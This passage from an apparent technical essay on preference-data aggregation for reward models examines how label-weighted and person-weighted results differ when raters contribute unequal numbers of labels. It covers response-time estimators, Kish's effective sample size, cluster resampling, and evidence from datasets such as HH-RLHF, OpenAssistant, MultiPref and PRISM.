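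The average decision time in this model is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$. With $b = 0.5$, the choice probabilities match those in the earlier example.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 55.3% | 0.249 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.062 |

Doubling the difference from 4 to 8 barely changes the choices but halves the decision time. Decision times also differ between the two populations that produced identical labels, averaging 0.203 in the divided population and 0.249 in the one where everybody slightly prefers B.

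The estimator multiplies each choice $z_i$, which is 1 for the first response and −1 for the second, by a number that depends on the time $t_i$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i), \qquad w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\big(c_k^2/t - 1\big)\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,b.$$

For quick decisions, $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t - 1/b$. With $b = 0.5$, a choice made in 0.05 units of time counts as 8, one made in 0.12 counts as 2.2, and one made in 0.5 counts as almost nothing. Echenique and colleagues prove that $w_b$ is the only smooth function that makes the expected value of each term equal the rater's true $v$, so the average of the terms estimates the average utility difference without assuming anything about how preferences vary between raters. With several attributes, they regress the same terms on the feature differences to estimate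 the raters' average coefficients.

The threshold $b$ is unknown, so it is estimated from the fastest responses. Even a rater with a strong preference needs some time to reach the threshold, and very quick answers become rarer as the threshold rises. With enough data, the estimated threshold and average utility converge to their true values, which brings the distortion down to 1.

This requires all raters to share one threshold. If thresholds differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the population. Suppose some raters have a threshold of 0.25 and others 0.5, and all have a true preference of 1. The estimator would use 0.25 for both groups, so it would correctly estimate a preference of 1 for the raters with the lower threshold but about 0.1 for the others. This would add a new implicit weight in favour of people who decide on little evidence. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating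 a separate threshold for each known group, such as each type of task, but this does not correct for differences within a group.

The first test of the estimator used synthetic data. As the sample grew, the Bradley-Terry fit's error stopped falling, while the new estimator's error kept shrinking. This confirms the mathematics, but the drift-diffusion model generated the data, so the result is not evidence that people decide as that model describes.

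The second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how closely each method recovered the average from anonymous samples. On a measure where 1 means the estimated coefficients point in exactly the right direction, the new estimator reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, since the angle of error fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6 and there were only two coefficients to estimate.

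Chatbot responses are a harder case than sums of money because comparing two long answers may consist mostly of reading, so a slow reader could look indifferent. The method can subtract the same fixed reading time for everyone, but Echenique and colleagues leave random or varying delays to future work. For long responses, they suggest adding a feature to the linear model. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so nobody can yet run the test on existing data. Raters who learned that fast answers count for more could also gain influence by clicking faster, and the formula does not cap that influence.

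### Comparing intensities between people

Average utility adds one person's benefit to another's, and a long-standing objection is that no observation can show that both are measured in the same units. A rater's labels can look the same whether the rater has a strong preference or just chooses carefully, so the minority with apparently strong preferences in the first example may gain no more from their preferred response than the other raters gain from theirs. If the minority's benefit is 1 unit, average utility is 0.5 higher for B, and the pooled reward ranked B first correctly.

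Echenique and colleagues reply that refusing all comparisons of utility between people leads to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. They cite a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which traces this result to the assumption that utilities are only rankings and cannot be compared. Maximising average utility becomes a coherent rule if the size of a unit of utility can be compared between raters. The rule does not require knowing who is better off overall, because adding a constant to all of one rater's utilities leaves the order of the averages unchanged.

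This reply explains why a common unit would be useful, but it does not show that response times supply one. The drift-diffusion estimator measures preferences relative to the noise in a rater's evidence and assumes that this noise is the same for everyone. If a doctor sees at once which of two medical answers is better, while a patient with far more at stake hesitates, the estimator would assign the doctor the stronger preference. Response times can therefore help separate a rater's caution from the intensity of their preference, but they cannot show whether a fast choice reflects expertise or a strong preference.

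The objection also applies to the standard method. A pooled reward trades raters' preferences off against each other, and in the first example it gives one rater with a preference of 4 as much weight as about 2.1 raters with a preference of 1. A developer could instead rescale each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and with only two responses it amounts to a majority vote. Price indices avoid the problem by adding up money, which has a common unit. This doesn't require a dollar to be worth the same to each household.

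A single ranking of responses that people disagree about requires some way of weighing one person's preferences against another's. Whether that weighting should reflect how strongly people feel is a separate, ethical question. Shirali and colleagues use average utility as their target, but they add that in some settings people may not have a stable reward function. Developers would then have to define their goal by how often people choose each response.

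## Measuring the gap between label-weighted and person-weighted results

A developer can measure how much label weighting and person weighting differ in a dataset before deciding which is right. Biostatisticians study the same comparison under the name "informative cluster size". Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the example of a dental study in which patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. The average condition is better when every tooth counts equally than when every patient does, because patients with healthy mouths supply more teeth. In feedback data, raters correspond to patients and labels to teeth.

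### What the dataset must contain

The dataset needs an identifier that links each rater's labels across prompts, so that labels per rater can be counted. The identifier can be a random code instead of a name. The dataset must also include the individual labels, because a majority vote or an average score doesn't show who disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing each annotator's own preferences and notes that HelpSteer2 originally came with only mean scores, although a later update added the individual ones.

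Several raters should also have judged the same prompts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of annotators in four datasets but could use only two. The HelpSteer2 release Jha examined had no annotator identities. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rated the same item. A developer could still compare PRISM's raters on an attribute such as length, but any difference might come from their prompts.

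It is best to list the attributes before looking at any results, as Jha wrote down decision rules before each run. With 20 attributes and the usual 5% significance threshold, about one will seem to show a gap by chance.

### Win rates under both weightings

The first step needs no reward model. Take length as the attribute, and keep the pairs in which one response is clearly longer, say by at least 50 words. For each rater $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of labels on these pairs and $p_i$ the share of them that favour the longer response. The label-weighted win rate pools all the labels, while the person-weighted one is the simple average of the $p_i$. With $M$ raters who give $\bar n$ labels on average, the difference is

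$$P^{\text{label}} - P^{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \left(\frac{n_i}{\bar n} - 1\right) p_i = \mathrm{CV}^2 \, b.$$

The middle expression is the covariance already calculated for the ten raters. As in Ley's decomposition, it equals a variance times a slope. $\mathrm{CV}$ is the coefficient of variation of the label counts (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and $b$ is the slope of the least-squares line of the raters' win rates against $n_i/\bar n$.

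In the ten-rater example, two raters give 4 times the average number of labels and eight give a quarter of it, so $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is (2 × 3² + 8 × 0.75²) / 10 = 2.25. The win rate rises from 40% to 80% as the relative count rises from 0.25 to 4, a slope of 0.107. Multiplying 2.25 by 0.107 gives 0.24, the 24-point gap between the label-weighted win rate of 72% and the person-weighted win rate of 48%.

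The identity holds even if the true relationship between label counts and preferences is curved, because it uses the slope only to summarise the covariance. By contrast, medical statisticians who model how outcomes depend on cluster size must choose the right curve. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* therefore advises comparing the two averages directly, and reports that no formal test for informative cluster size exists.

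The gap also equals $\mathrm{CV}$ times the standard deviation of the raters' win rates times the correlation between win rate and label count. In the example, this is 1.5 × 16 points × 1. The correlation is 1 only because the example has two kinds of rater. With a correlation of 0.2, the same unequal label counts and the same amount of disagreement would produce a gap of less than 5 points.

### The effective number of raters

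The second step is to report how concentrated the influence is. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the precision that a survey loses when its respondents have unequal weights. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for survey weighting, gives it in a form that carries over to raters if each rater's weight is the number of labels:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}.$$

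For the ten raters this is 10 / 3.25, or about 3.1. If the developer repeatedly recruited a new set of raters and learned each one's preferences exactly, the label-weighted average would vary between sets about as much as a simple average of three raters.

That interpretation assumes that label counts are unrelated to preferences. *balance* (2023), a paper on another survey package, uses Kish's term "haphazard" for weights that are unrelated to the answers. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, derives a correction for surveys in which the weights and answers are correlated. In the ten-rater example, label counts and preferences are strongly related, so 3.1 is an unreliable guide to the standard error.

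The effective number of raters is still worth reporting because it limits how large the gap can be. With an effective number of 9.9 out of 10, the gap could not exceed about 5 percentage points, even if half the raters always chose the longer response and half never did. A low number makes a large gap possible but does not show that there is one. In *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, Little and Vartivarian similarly point out that Kish's formula measures the variance that survey weights add, not the bias they remove.

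The developer should recalculate the number for each attribute, because the raters who supply most of the labels about length may supply few of the labels about warmth.

Person weighting reduces precision. The same formula, applied to labels instead of raters, shows that the 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 308 equally weighted ones. If these ten raters were the only people of interest, the standard error would be 2.8 points for the person-weighted win rate and 1.3 for the label-weighted one.

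### Fitting the reward model twice

The third step is to train the reward model twice on the same labels, because win rates on one attribute cannot show what the model learns from many attributes at once. The first run gives each label a weight of 1, and the second gives each label a weight of $\bar n/n_i$. The second set of weights gives every rater the same total and still averages 1 per label, so any penalty on large coefficients keeps the same strength relative to the labels. In the example, a frequent rater's label would count 0.25 and an occasional rater's would count 4. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) shows that weighting individual labels in the Bradley-Terry loss is practical with real human preference data, though it does so to specialise a reward model for a target task.

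The developer then scores the same held-out pairs with both reward models. Single scores are not comparable, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores, so the comparison should use the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Two useful measures are the share of pairs that the models rank in opposite orders and the average change in the reward difference. Training results also depend on chance, through the order of the data and any random starting values. Retraining with the same weighting and a different random seed shows how much of the change would have occurred without a change in weighting.

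If all raters judge similar pairs and the logistic curve is about equally steep for each of them, the change in the reward difference is approximately

$$\Delta r^{\text{label}} - \Delta r^{\text{person}} \approx \mathrm{CV}^2 \sum_j b_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the responses on attribute $j$, and $b_j$ is the slope of the raters' own coefficients for that attribute against relative label count. In the ten-rater example the approximation gives 1.08, close to the true change of 1.02 (from −0.08 to 0.94).

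The product shows that a gap requires three conditions. Raters must give different numbers of labels, or $\mathrm{CV}$ is zero. Frequent and occasional raters must have different tastes on average, or the slopes are zero. And the two responses must differ on an attribute whose slope is not zero, or both models score them alike, however much the raters disagree about other attributes. A developer who tests the models on pairs of similar length could therefore miss a large disagreement about length. As with price indices, the three conditions do not guarantee a gap, because terms with opposite signs can cancel.

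The formula has the same form as Ley's, with attribute differences in place of price relatives. Ley can also write the sum as a covariance across goods, because the slopes of budget shares add up to zero. That step may not work here, because a rater's coefficients have no fixed total and their slopes need not add up to zero.

For example, suppose the slopes are 0.2 for cited sources and 0.1 for worked examples, and one response has one more of each. With $\mathrm{CV}^2$ at 2.25, changing the weights changes the reward difference by 2.25 × 0.3, or about 0.68. A covariance across attributes would be zero, because the responses differ by 1 on both. Weights can thus affect the comparison of two responses that differ equally on every attribute, although they cannot affect inflation when all prices rise by 5%. An average across attributes would also have little meaning, since it would depend on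 whether the developer measured length in words or in hundreds of words. The covariance across raters, which gave the 24 points, does not have this problem.

### The rater that the pooled reward fits best

Muellbauer and Deaton looked for the household whose budget came closest to the official weights, and found it well above the middle of the spending distribution. The fourth step is to do the same for raters, by finding those whose choices the pooled reward predicts best and checking where they rank by label count. This step should use labels held out from training, because a reward model may have memorised some of the labels it was trained on.

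Excess loss is a better measure than prediction error for finding the raters whom the reward fits poorly. It subtracts the loss that would remain if the prediction matched the rater's own win rate exactly. Prediction error alone would pick the wrong raters, because consistent people are easier to predict. In the example, the label-weighted reward gives the longer response a 72% chance of winning. Under this prediction, a rater who chooses it 95% of the time would have an average logistic loss of 0.38, and one who chooses it 80% of the time would have a higher loss of 0.52, even though 72% is much closer to 80% than to 95%. Excess loss is 0.18 for the first rater and 0.02 for the second.

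| | Frequent raters | Occasional raters |
|---|---|---|
| Own win rate for the longer response | 80% | 40% |
| Excess loss, label-weighted reward (72%) | 0.017 | 0.222 |
| Excess loss, person-weighted reward (48%) | 0.218 | 0.013 |

The two frequent raters are the top fifth of raters by label count. Label weighting fits them best, so the best-fitted rater is at about the 90th percentile, the middle of that range. Person weighting fits the other eight best, and the middle of their range is the 40th percentile. In a real dataset, the single best-fitted rater would depend heavily on chance, so the median percentile of the best-fitted tenth would be a more stable measure.

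Ley's result about the matching household also has a counterpart for raters. If win rate is linear in label count, the pooled win rate equals that of a rater who gives $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$ times the average number of labels. In the example, such a rater would give 325 labels and have a win rate of 72%, although nobody in the dataset gave 325.

A rater's own preferences are unknown, and estimating them from the same labels used to measure the loss makes the fit look better than it is, which inflates the excess loss. The inflation is roughly $k/(2n_i)$ for a rater with $n_i$ labels and $k$ fitted coefficients, so it matters most for raters with few labels. For 25 labels and one coefficient it is 0.02, more than the frequent raters' excess loss under label weighting. With ten coefficients it is 0.2, which could make occasional raters look badly represented when they are not. One remedy is to pool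 raters with similar label counts and fit one set of preferences per group.

### How uncertain the gap is

Labels from the same person resemble each other, so 400 labels from one rater contain much less information about raters in general than 400 labels from 400 raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that when each label comes from an independently drawn annotator, the plain average of the labels is an unbiased estimate of the average annotator's preference $p$, with variance $p(1-p)/m$ for $m$ labels. The standard error of the 72% would be 1.4 points under that assumption, but the assumption fails here because the ten raters each gave many labels.

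The fifth step is therefore to resample whole raters. The developer randomly draws ten raters from the original ten, with replacement, and keeps all of each rater's labels. A rater drawn twice counts as two raters. The developer then recalculates both win rates and the gap from the same draw, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The number of labels varies between draws, as it should, because a new recruitment round would not bring in exactly two frequent raters.

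A check that takes less computation is to leave out one rater at a time and recompute the estimate. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, recommends showing the resulting estimates in a table or histogram, since a large change when one group (here, a rater) is left out identifies that group as influential. The same estimates can be used to calculate a jackknife standard error.

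| Method | Standard error of label-weighted win rate (points) | Standard error of gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling labels | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Leaving out one rater at a time | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Resampling raters | 10.5 | 7.1 |

Leaving out one rater makes the gap look far more certain than resampling raters does. Removing one of the two frequent raters reduces the gap only from 24 points to 22, because the other has the same tastes. Removing both eliminates it. Resampling omits both from 11% of draws, where the gap is zero. Across the middle 95% of draws, the gap ranges from 0 to 24 points. The dataset is therefore strong evidence of what its own ten raters prefer, but weak evidence of what another ten would prefer.

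Resampling raters can also fail when some raters gave very many labels. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, prove that the usual standard errors and bootstraps (methods that resample the data) are unreliable when the largest clusters, here the sets of labels from the busiest raters, are too big to ignore. Standard theory requires the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of observations, to approach zero as clusters are added, so a large value is a warning sign. In the ten-rater example it is 400² / 1,000 = 160. More raters do not necessarily help, since the value is 250 for a dataset of 100,000 labels in which the busiest rater gave 5,000. Chiang and colleagues tested 31 published economics articles and rejected the usual normal approximation for 24 of them.

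One proposed remedy is subsampling, which recalculates the estimate on many smaller sets of clusters and still estimates the original quantity. Another is to reweight clusters by size, which tolerates even more extreme inequality in cluster size but changes the quantity being estimated. A developer who wants to know the uncertainty of the label-weighted result therefore needs subsampling.

Some newer bootstraps based on leaving out clusters may handle uneven cluster sizes better than the standard ones. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested them on artificial samples with 50 clusters, sized in proportion to the number of companies incorporated in each US state, so the cluster for Delaware was far larger than the rest. They worked well, but they could still fail with other patterns of cluster sizes.

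If the raters judged only a few shared prompts, the prompts are a second source of uncertainty, and a developer may want to resample both raters and prompts. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) extends its two-way method to clusters of unequal size, but assumes that a cluster's size is independent of its effect on the outcome. A gap between label-weighted and person-weighted results usually means this assumption is false.

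Retraining a large reward model thousands of times would be too expensive. A developer could instead keep its learned features fixed and refit only the last layer, which is an ordinary logistic regression. This does not capture uncertainty in the features, so a few full retrainings on resampled raters are a useful check.

### Gaps that do not come from taste

Label-weighted and person-weighted results can differ even when raters agree about everything, if the raters see different mixes of prompts. Suppose, as before, that all ten prefer the longer response 80% of the time on programming questions and 40% of the time on medical ones, but that everyone now judges both subjects. Each frequent rater judges 300 programming pairs and 100 medical pairs, while each occasional rater judges 5 and 20. The longer response then wins 70% of the frequent raters' comparisons and 48% of the occasional raters'.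 The label-weighted result is 65.6% and the person-weighted result is 52.4%, a gap of about 13 points.

The gap is zero for both subjects when calculated separately for each. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* describes double weighting, which does this in one calculation. For feedback, this method divides each label's weight by the number of labels its rater gave on the same subject. Every rater then contributes equally to both subjects and has a win rate of 60%.

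This requires every rater to have judged every subject. A variant for incomplete data uses the number of labels each rater would be expected to give on a subject. Seaman and colleagues criticise this variant because its result describes an imaginary population and depends on how the analyst predicts those numbers. No formula can recover what a rater who never judged a medical answer would have preferred. When some raters have not judged a subject, a developer can only report the gap among those who have, or collect more labels.

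Careless rating can also produce a gap that looks like a difference in preferences. Suppose everyone prefers the longer response 30% of the time, but the two frequent raters click at random on half their pairs. They then choose the longer response 40% of the time, which creates a gap of 6 points between the label-weighted and person-weighted results. Showing raters some pairs twice would reveal the carelessness, since a careless rater's second choice often differs from the first.

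Careful raters can be inconsistent too. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that people often answer without a stable preference. In another dataset, PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, so the inconsistency did not simply average out. If inconsistency also varies with the number of labels a person gives, it will create an additional gap between label-weighted and person-weighted results.

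Summary figures for PRISM and PluriHarms happen to illustrate the two weightings. When PRISM participants rated near-identical items, 19.9% of all pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points, but the median participant's own rate was 56.4%. In PluriHarms, where each of 100 people had about seven such pairs, the two figures were 35.7% and 36.7%. One possible reason for the difference in PRISM is that some participants had more pairs than others. Another is that a median can be far from a mean, especially when many people's rates are based on one or two pairs.

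When each rater has few labels, raters also appear to disagree more than they do. If a rater has 25 labels and a true win rate of 40%, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so eight identical raters would appear to differ considerably. These errors don't bias the gap if they are unrelated to label count, because they average out across raters. But they make it risky to average the raters' log-odds instead of their win rates, since a rater with three labels that all favour the longer response has infinite log-odds.

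### Gaps that cancel

An attribute such as length can combine features that frequent raters value more than occasional raters do with features that they value less. Suppose half of the longer responses in the example are longer because they show more steps, and half because they contain more caveats.

| Reason for extra length | Frequent raters | Occasional raters | Label-weighted | Person-weighted | Gap (points) |
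|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% | +24 |
| More caveats | 40% | 80% | 48% | 72% | −24 |
| All longer responses | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A developer who tests only length would conclude that the weights do not matter, even though the weights decide which response wins in both kinds of pair. Using broad categories of goods similarly makes the plutocratic gap look too small, partly because budget shares for broad categories vary less with spending than shares for narrow ones, as Ley explains.

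Gaps can cancel across subjects, just as they do across years in the Spanish price data. Jha found a related pattern between groups of annotators: experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of the pairs where each group was unanimous, but their labels ranked the six language models in the same order. Agreement on average scores is little reassurance, because a reward model learns from individual pairs.

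Averaging the absolute gaps across subjects keeps positive and negative gaps from canceling, but sampling error inflates the average. If ten subjects all have a true gap of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the average absolute gap will still be about 4 points. A developer can correct for this by averaging the squared gaps and subtracting the average squared standard error.

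Grouping raters can also hide part of the gap. Martin grouped households so that rare purchases would average out, and a developer might group raters because many have few labels. Suppose the developer splits the ten raters into a busier half and a less busy half, pools the labels within each, and counts the halves equally. The win rate is then 58% instead of 48%, and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 14, because the two frequent raters still dominate their half. With five groups of two, the win rate is 48% again. A developer who has to group raters should check whether the estimate changes as the groups get smaller.

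## What existing feedback datasets show

Public feedback datasets offer good evidence that some raters give far more labels than others and that raters disagree. They offer much less evidence on whether frequent and occasional raters want different things, which determines whether label weighting and person weighting give different results. Researchers have mostly compared other groups of raters, such as experts and crowdworkers.

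### How unevenly raters contribute

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers to chat with a language model and choose between two responses at each turn. When the researchers vetted the workers, they found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

That limits the effective number of raters. If the 20 people contributed equally, each gave 4% of the labels, and the effective number is at most 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31, regardless of how many others supplied the rest. The limit is lower if the 20 contributed unequally. It applies to the data at the time of vetting and may not hold for the finished dataset of about 162,000 comparisons, because the company later hired more workers through another site, Upwork.

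The vetting affected whose preferences counted. From the most prolific workers, Bai and colleagues chose whom to keep working with based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who write well also judge responses well, but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They gave every comparison in the dataset equal weight, which is label weighting. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences.

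Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices about 63% of the time. With agreement this low, the weight given to each rater could matter a lot, although the disagreement reflects carelessness and difficult comparisons as well as differences in taste.

Bai and colleagues also tested how far they could trust their reward models by splitting the dataset in half, training a reward model on each half, and using one to score language models trained against the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. If the split was random, the same prolific workers almost certainly appeared in both halves, so the test could detect overfitting to individual labels but not to those workers' shared tastes. Putting each worker's labels entirely in one half would test for both.

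*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who labeled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, so the effective number of raters could not exceed about 40. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group who gave no training labels, which let it check the model against the judgments of people with no weight in the reward. Members of that group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

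Having more contributors does not guarantee that contributions are spread more evenly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages and rated one another's work. The 461,292 quality ratings average 34 per volunteer, but a small number of volunteers made a large share of all contributions. Points and leaderboards encouraged people to do more, and some users may have automated their entries. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most active users. The effective number of raters must be well below 13,500, but it can't be calculated from the average alone.

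The power users could also influence the comparison set, because OpenAssistant trained its reward models on rankings of replies written by volunteers. For each prompt, the project merged several people's rankings into one with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that gives priority to the largest head-to-head majorities. Everyone who ranked the replies to a prompt had one vote on it, but active volunteers voted on more prompts.

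In a survey of the volunteers, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people responded, about 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. The survey may therefore describe the person behind a typical label better than it describes the typical volunteer.

### Replacing one group of raters with another

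Raters disagree often enough for weights to matter. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding cases of only slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. These figures do not show that label weighting and person weighting produce different results, because the people on each side may give similar numbers of labels.

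Jha used the MultiPref dataset to measure what happens when one group's labels entirely replace another's, the largest possible change in the groups' weights. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, a benchmark with different models, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged some of the same pairs.

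| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Crowdworkers and experts | Authors and recruited experts |
| Pairs with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups' labels differ, including ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups prefer opposite responses | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that change rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The two experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha used only pairs on which each group was unanimous. On the full dataset, the groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

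Two pairs of experts would sometimes reach opposite conclusions too, so not all of the 9.2% reflects a difference between experts and crowdworkers. One could get a baseline by regrouping the four annotators on each item into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting how often two unanimous pairs disagree. If that rate were also about 9%, expertise would explain little of the disagreement.

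The models' average win rates give better evidence of a systematic difference. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two groups therefore probably have somewhat different tastes, but even shifting all the weight from one to the other changed no model's win rate by more than 3 points.

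Two models swap places only if the change of raters shifts their win rates by amounts that differ by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models 4.3 points apart therefore have a 5% chance of swapping, while the closest pair in MultiPref, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance. If models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change rank would be 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty. The ranking on a small leaderboard can therefore stay the same when the raters change simply because its models are far apart.

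The exact probabilities are less certain than Jha suggests. Jha considers the calculation reliable partly because resampling the real data also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the calculation assumed evenly spaced models, and the gaps between the six real models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. For those gaps, the same calculation gives about 61%, so the agreement at 28% looks like a coincidence. Rankings are still more sensitive to who the raters are when models' scores are close together.

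One group's preferences may also persist when language models replace human raters. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref pairs. On the measure Jha had chosen in advance, which included all pairs, the models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points more often than with the experts', though for two of the models the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero. When Jha kept only the pairs on which a model gave the same answer in both presentation orders, the difference was 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but could not test this without knowing what data their developers had used.

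### The same number of labels from everyone

Label weighting and person weighting give the same result by design in the dataset from *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), which studied judgements about content moderation. Lerner and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and had each judge 20 pairs of comments, so the coefficient of variation of the label counts is zero. An earlier dataset on this task had let people label as many items as they liked, so a few active annotators might have supplied most of the labels.

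Each pair contained two similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups of people. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Everyone judged the same number of pairs from each of four categories (gender, race, religion and a mixture), so people had equal weight within each category as well as overall.

People whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments than people with at least a bachelor's degree, and political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats. The differences between men and women and between white and non-white annotators were not statistically significant.

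With differences of this size, changing the group weights has a limited effect. If 40% of graduates accepted unequal treatment, a 21% reduction in the odds would mean that about 35% of people with a high-school education did. Moving 20% of the total weight from one group to the other would then change the pooled figure by about 1 percentage point. The effect might be even smaller for ordinary comments, because Lerner and colleagues chose pairs that had divided earlier annotators.

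They also trained classifiers to predict how annotators thought the average American would answer, rather than what the annotators themselves thought. The new dataset was too difficult to learn from alone, so they added the earlier one, which had unequal label counts. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Classifier trained on labels from | Tested on Democrats | Tested on Republicans |
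|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Republicans | 58.0% | 58.9% |

Training on one party's labels instead of the other's made almost no difference to accuracy. Race made more difference. The classifier trained on white annotators' labels predicted both groups' labels better than the one trained on non-white annotators' labels, by 8.4 points for white annotators and 2.8 for non-white annotators. If the two groups' preferences conflicted, each group's labels should have been predicted better by the classifier trained on them, so the amount or consistency of the data may be a better explanation.

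Lerner and colleagues compared a classifier that counted every label equally with a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate demographic groups. The vote was significantly more accurate for eight of the nine groups they tested. Accuracy rose by about 4 points for both men and women, and 4 to 5 points for both white and non-white annotators. This is weak evidence for equal group weights, because changing weights usually improves the fit for some people at the expense of others, whereas combining several classifiers often improves predictions for everybody. The improvement may therefore have come from combining classifiers. Comparing this vote with one among classifiers trained on random groups of annotators would show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

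### One average calculated both ways

Ghafouri and colleagues used both weightings on real feedback, but only to average inconsistencies in participants' ratings. They found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant had rated the same response to the same prompt twice, on a scale up to 100, with ratings at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases by probable cause and averaged the differences, first counting each case equally and then each participant equally.

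| Probable cause | Each case equal | Each participant equal |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All 44 cases | 35.0 | 33.2 |

The two averages differ by less than half a point for every cause, but by 1.8 points overall and in the opposite direction. This may be because participants with several cases had more of the kinds that produce large differences, just as frequent raters may judge a different mix of subjects. Part of the 1.8 points may also be an error, since weighting the four case-level figures by their number of cases gives an average of about 34.6, not 35.0.

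These results provide little evidence about whether the weights would change a reward model trained on PRISM. A participant could be very inconsistent and still have the same average preferences as everyone else. The selection also makes a small gap more likely, because it leaves out every repeated rating that differed by less than 15 points.

An appendix to the same paper helps explain the larger gap between PRISM's two inconsistency rates, 19.9% for all pairs and 56.4% for the median participant. The 19.9% covers only 683 matched pairs. In a wider set of 43,933 pairs, the overall rate was 54.9%. The 56.4% probably comes from this wider set, in which case the two weightings give nearly the same rate. Many of these differences may not be inconsistencies, because the researchers matched the prompts, and a person can reasonably rate different responses differently.

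Changing the weights mattered more in PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the 13-point difference between the halves as the effect of excluding inconsistent annotators.

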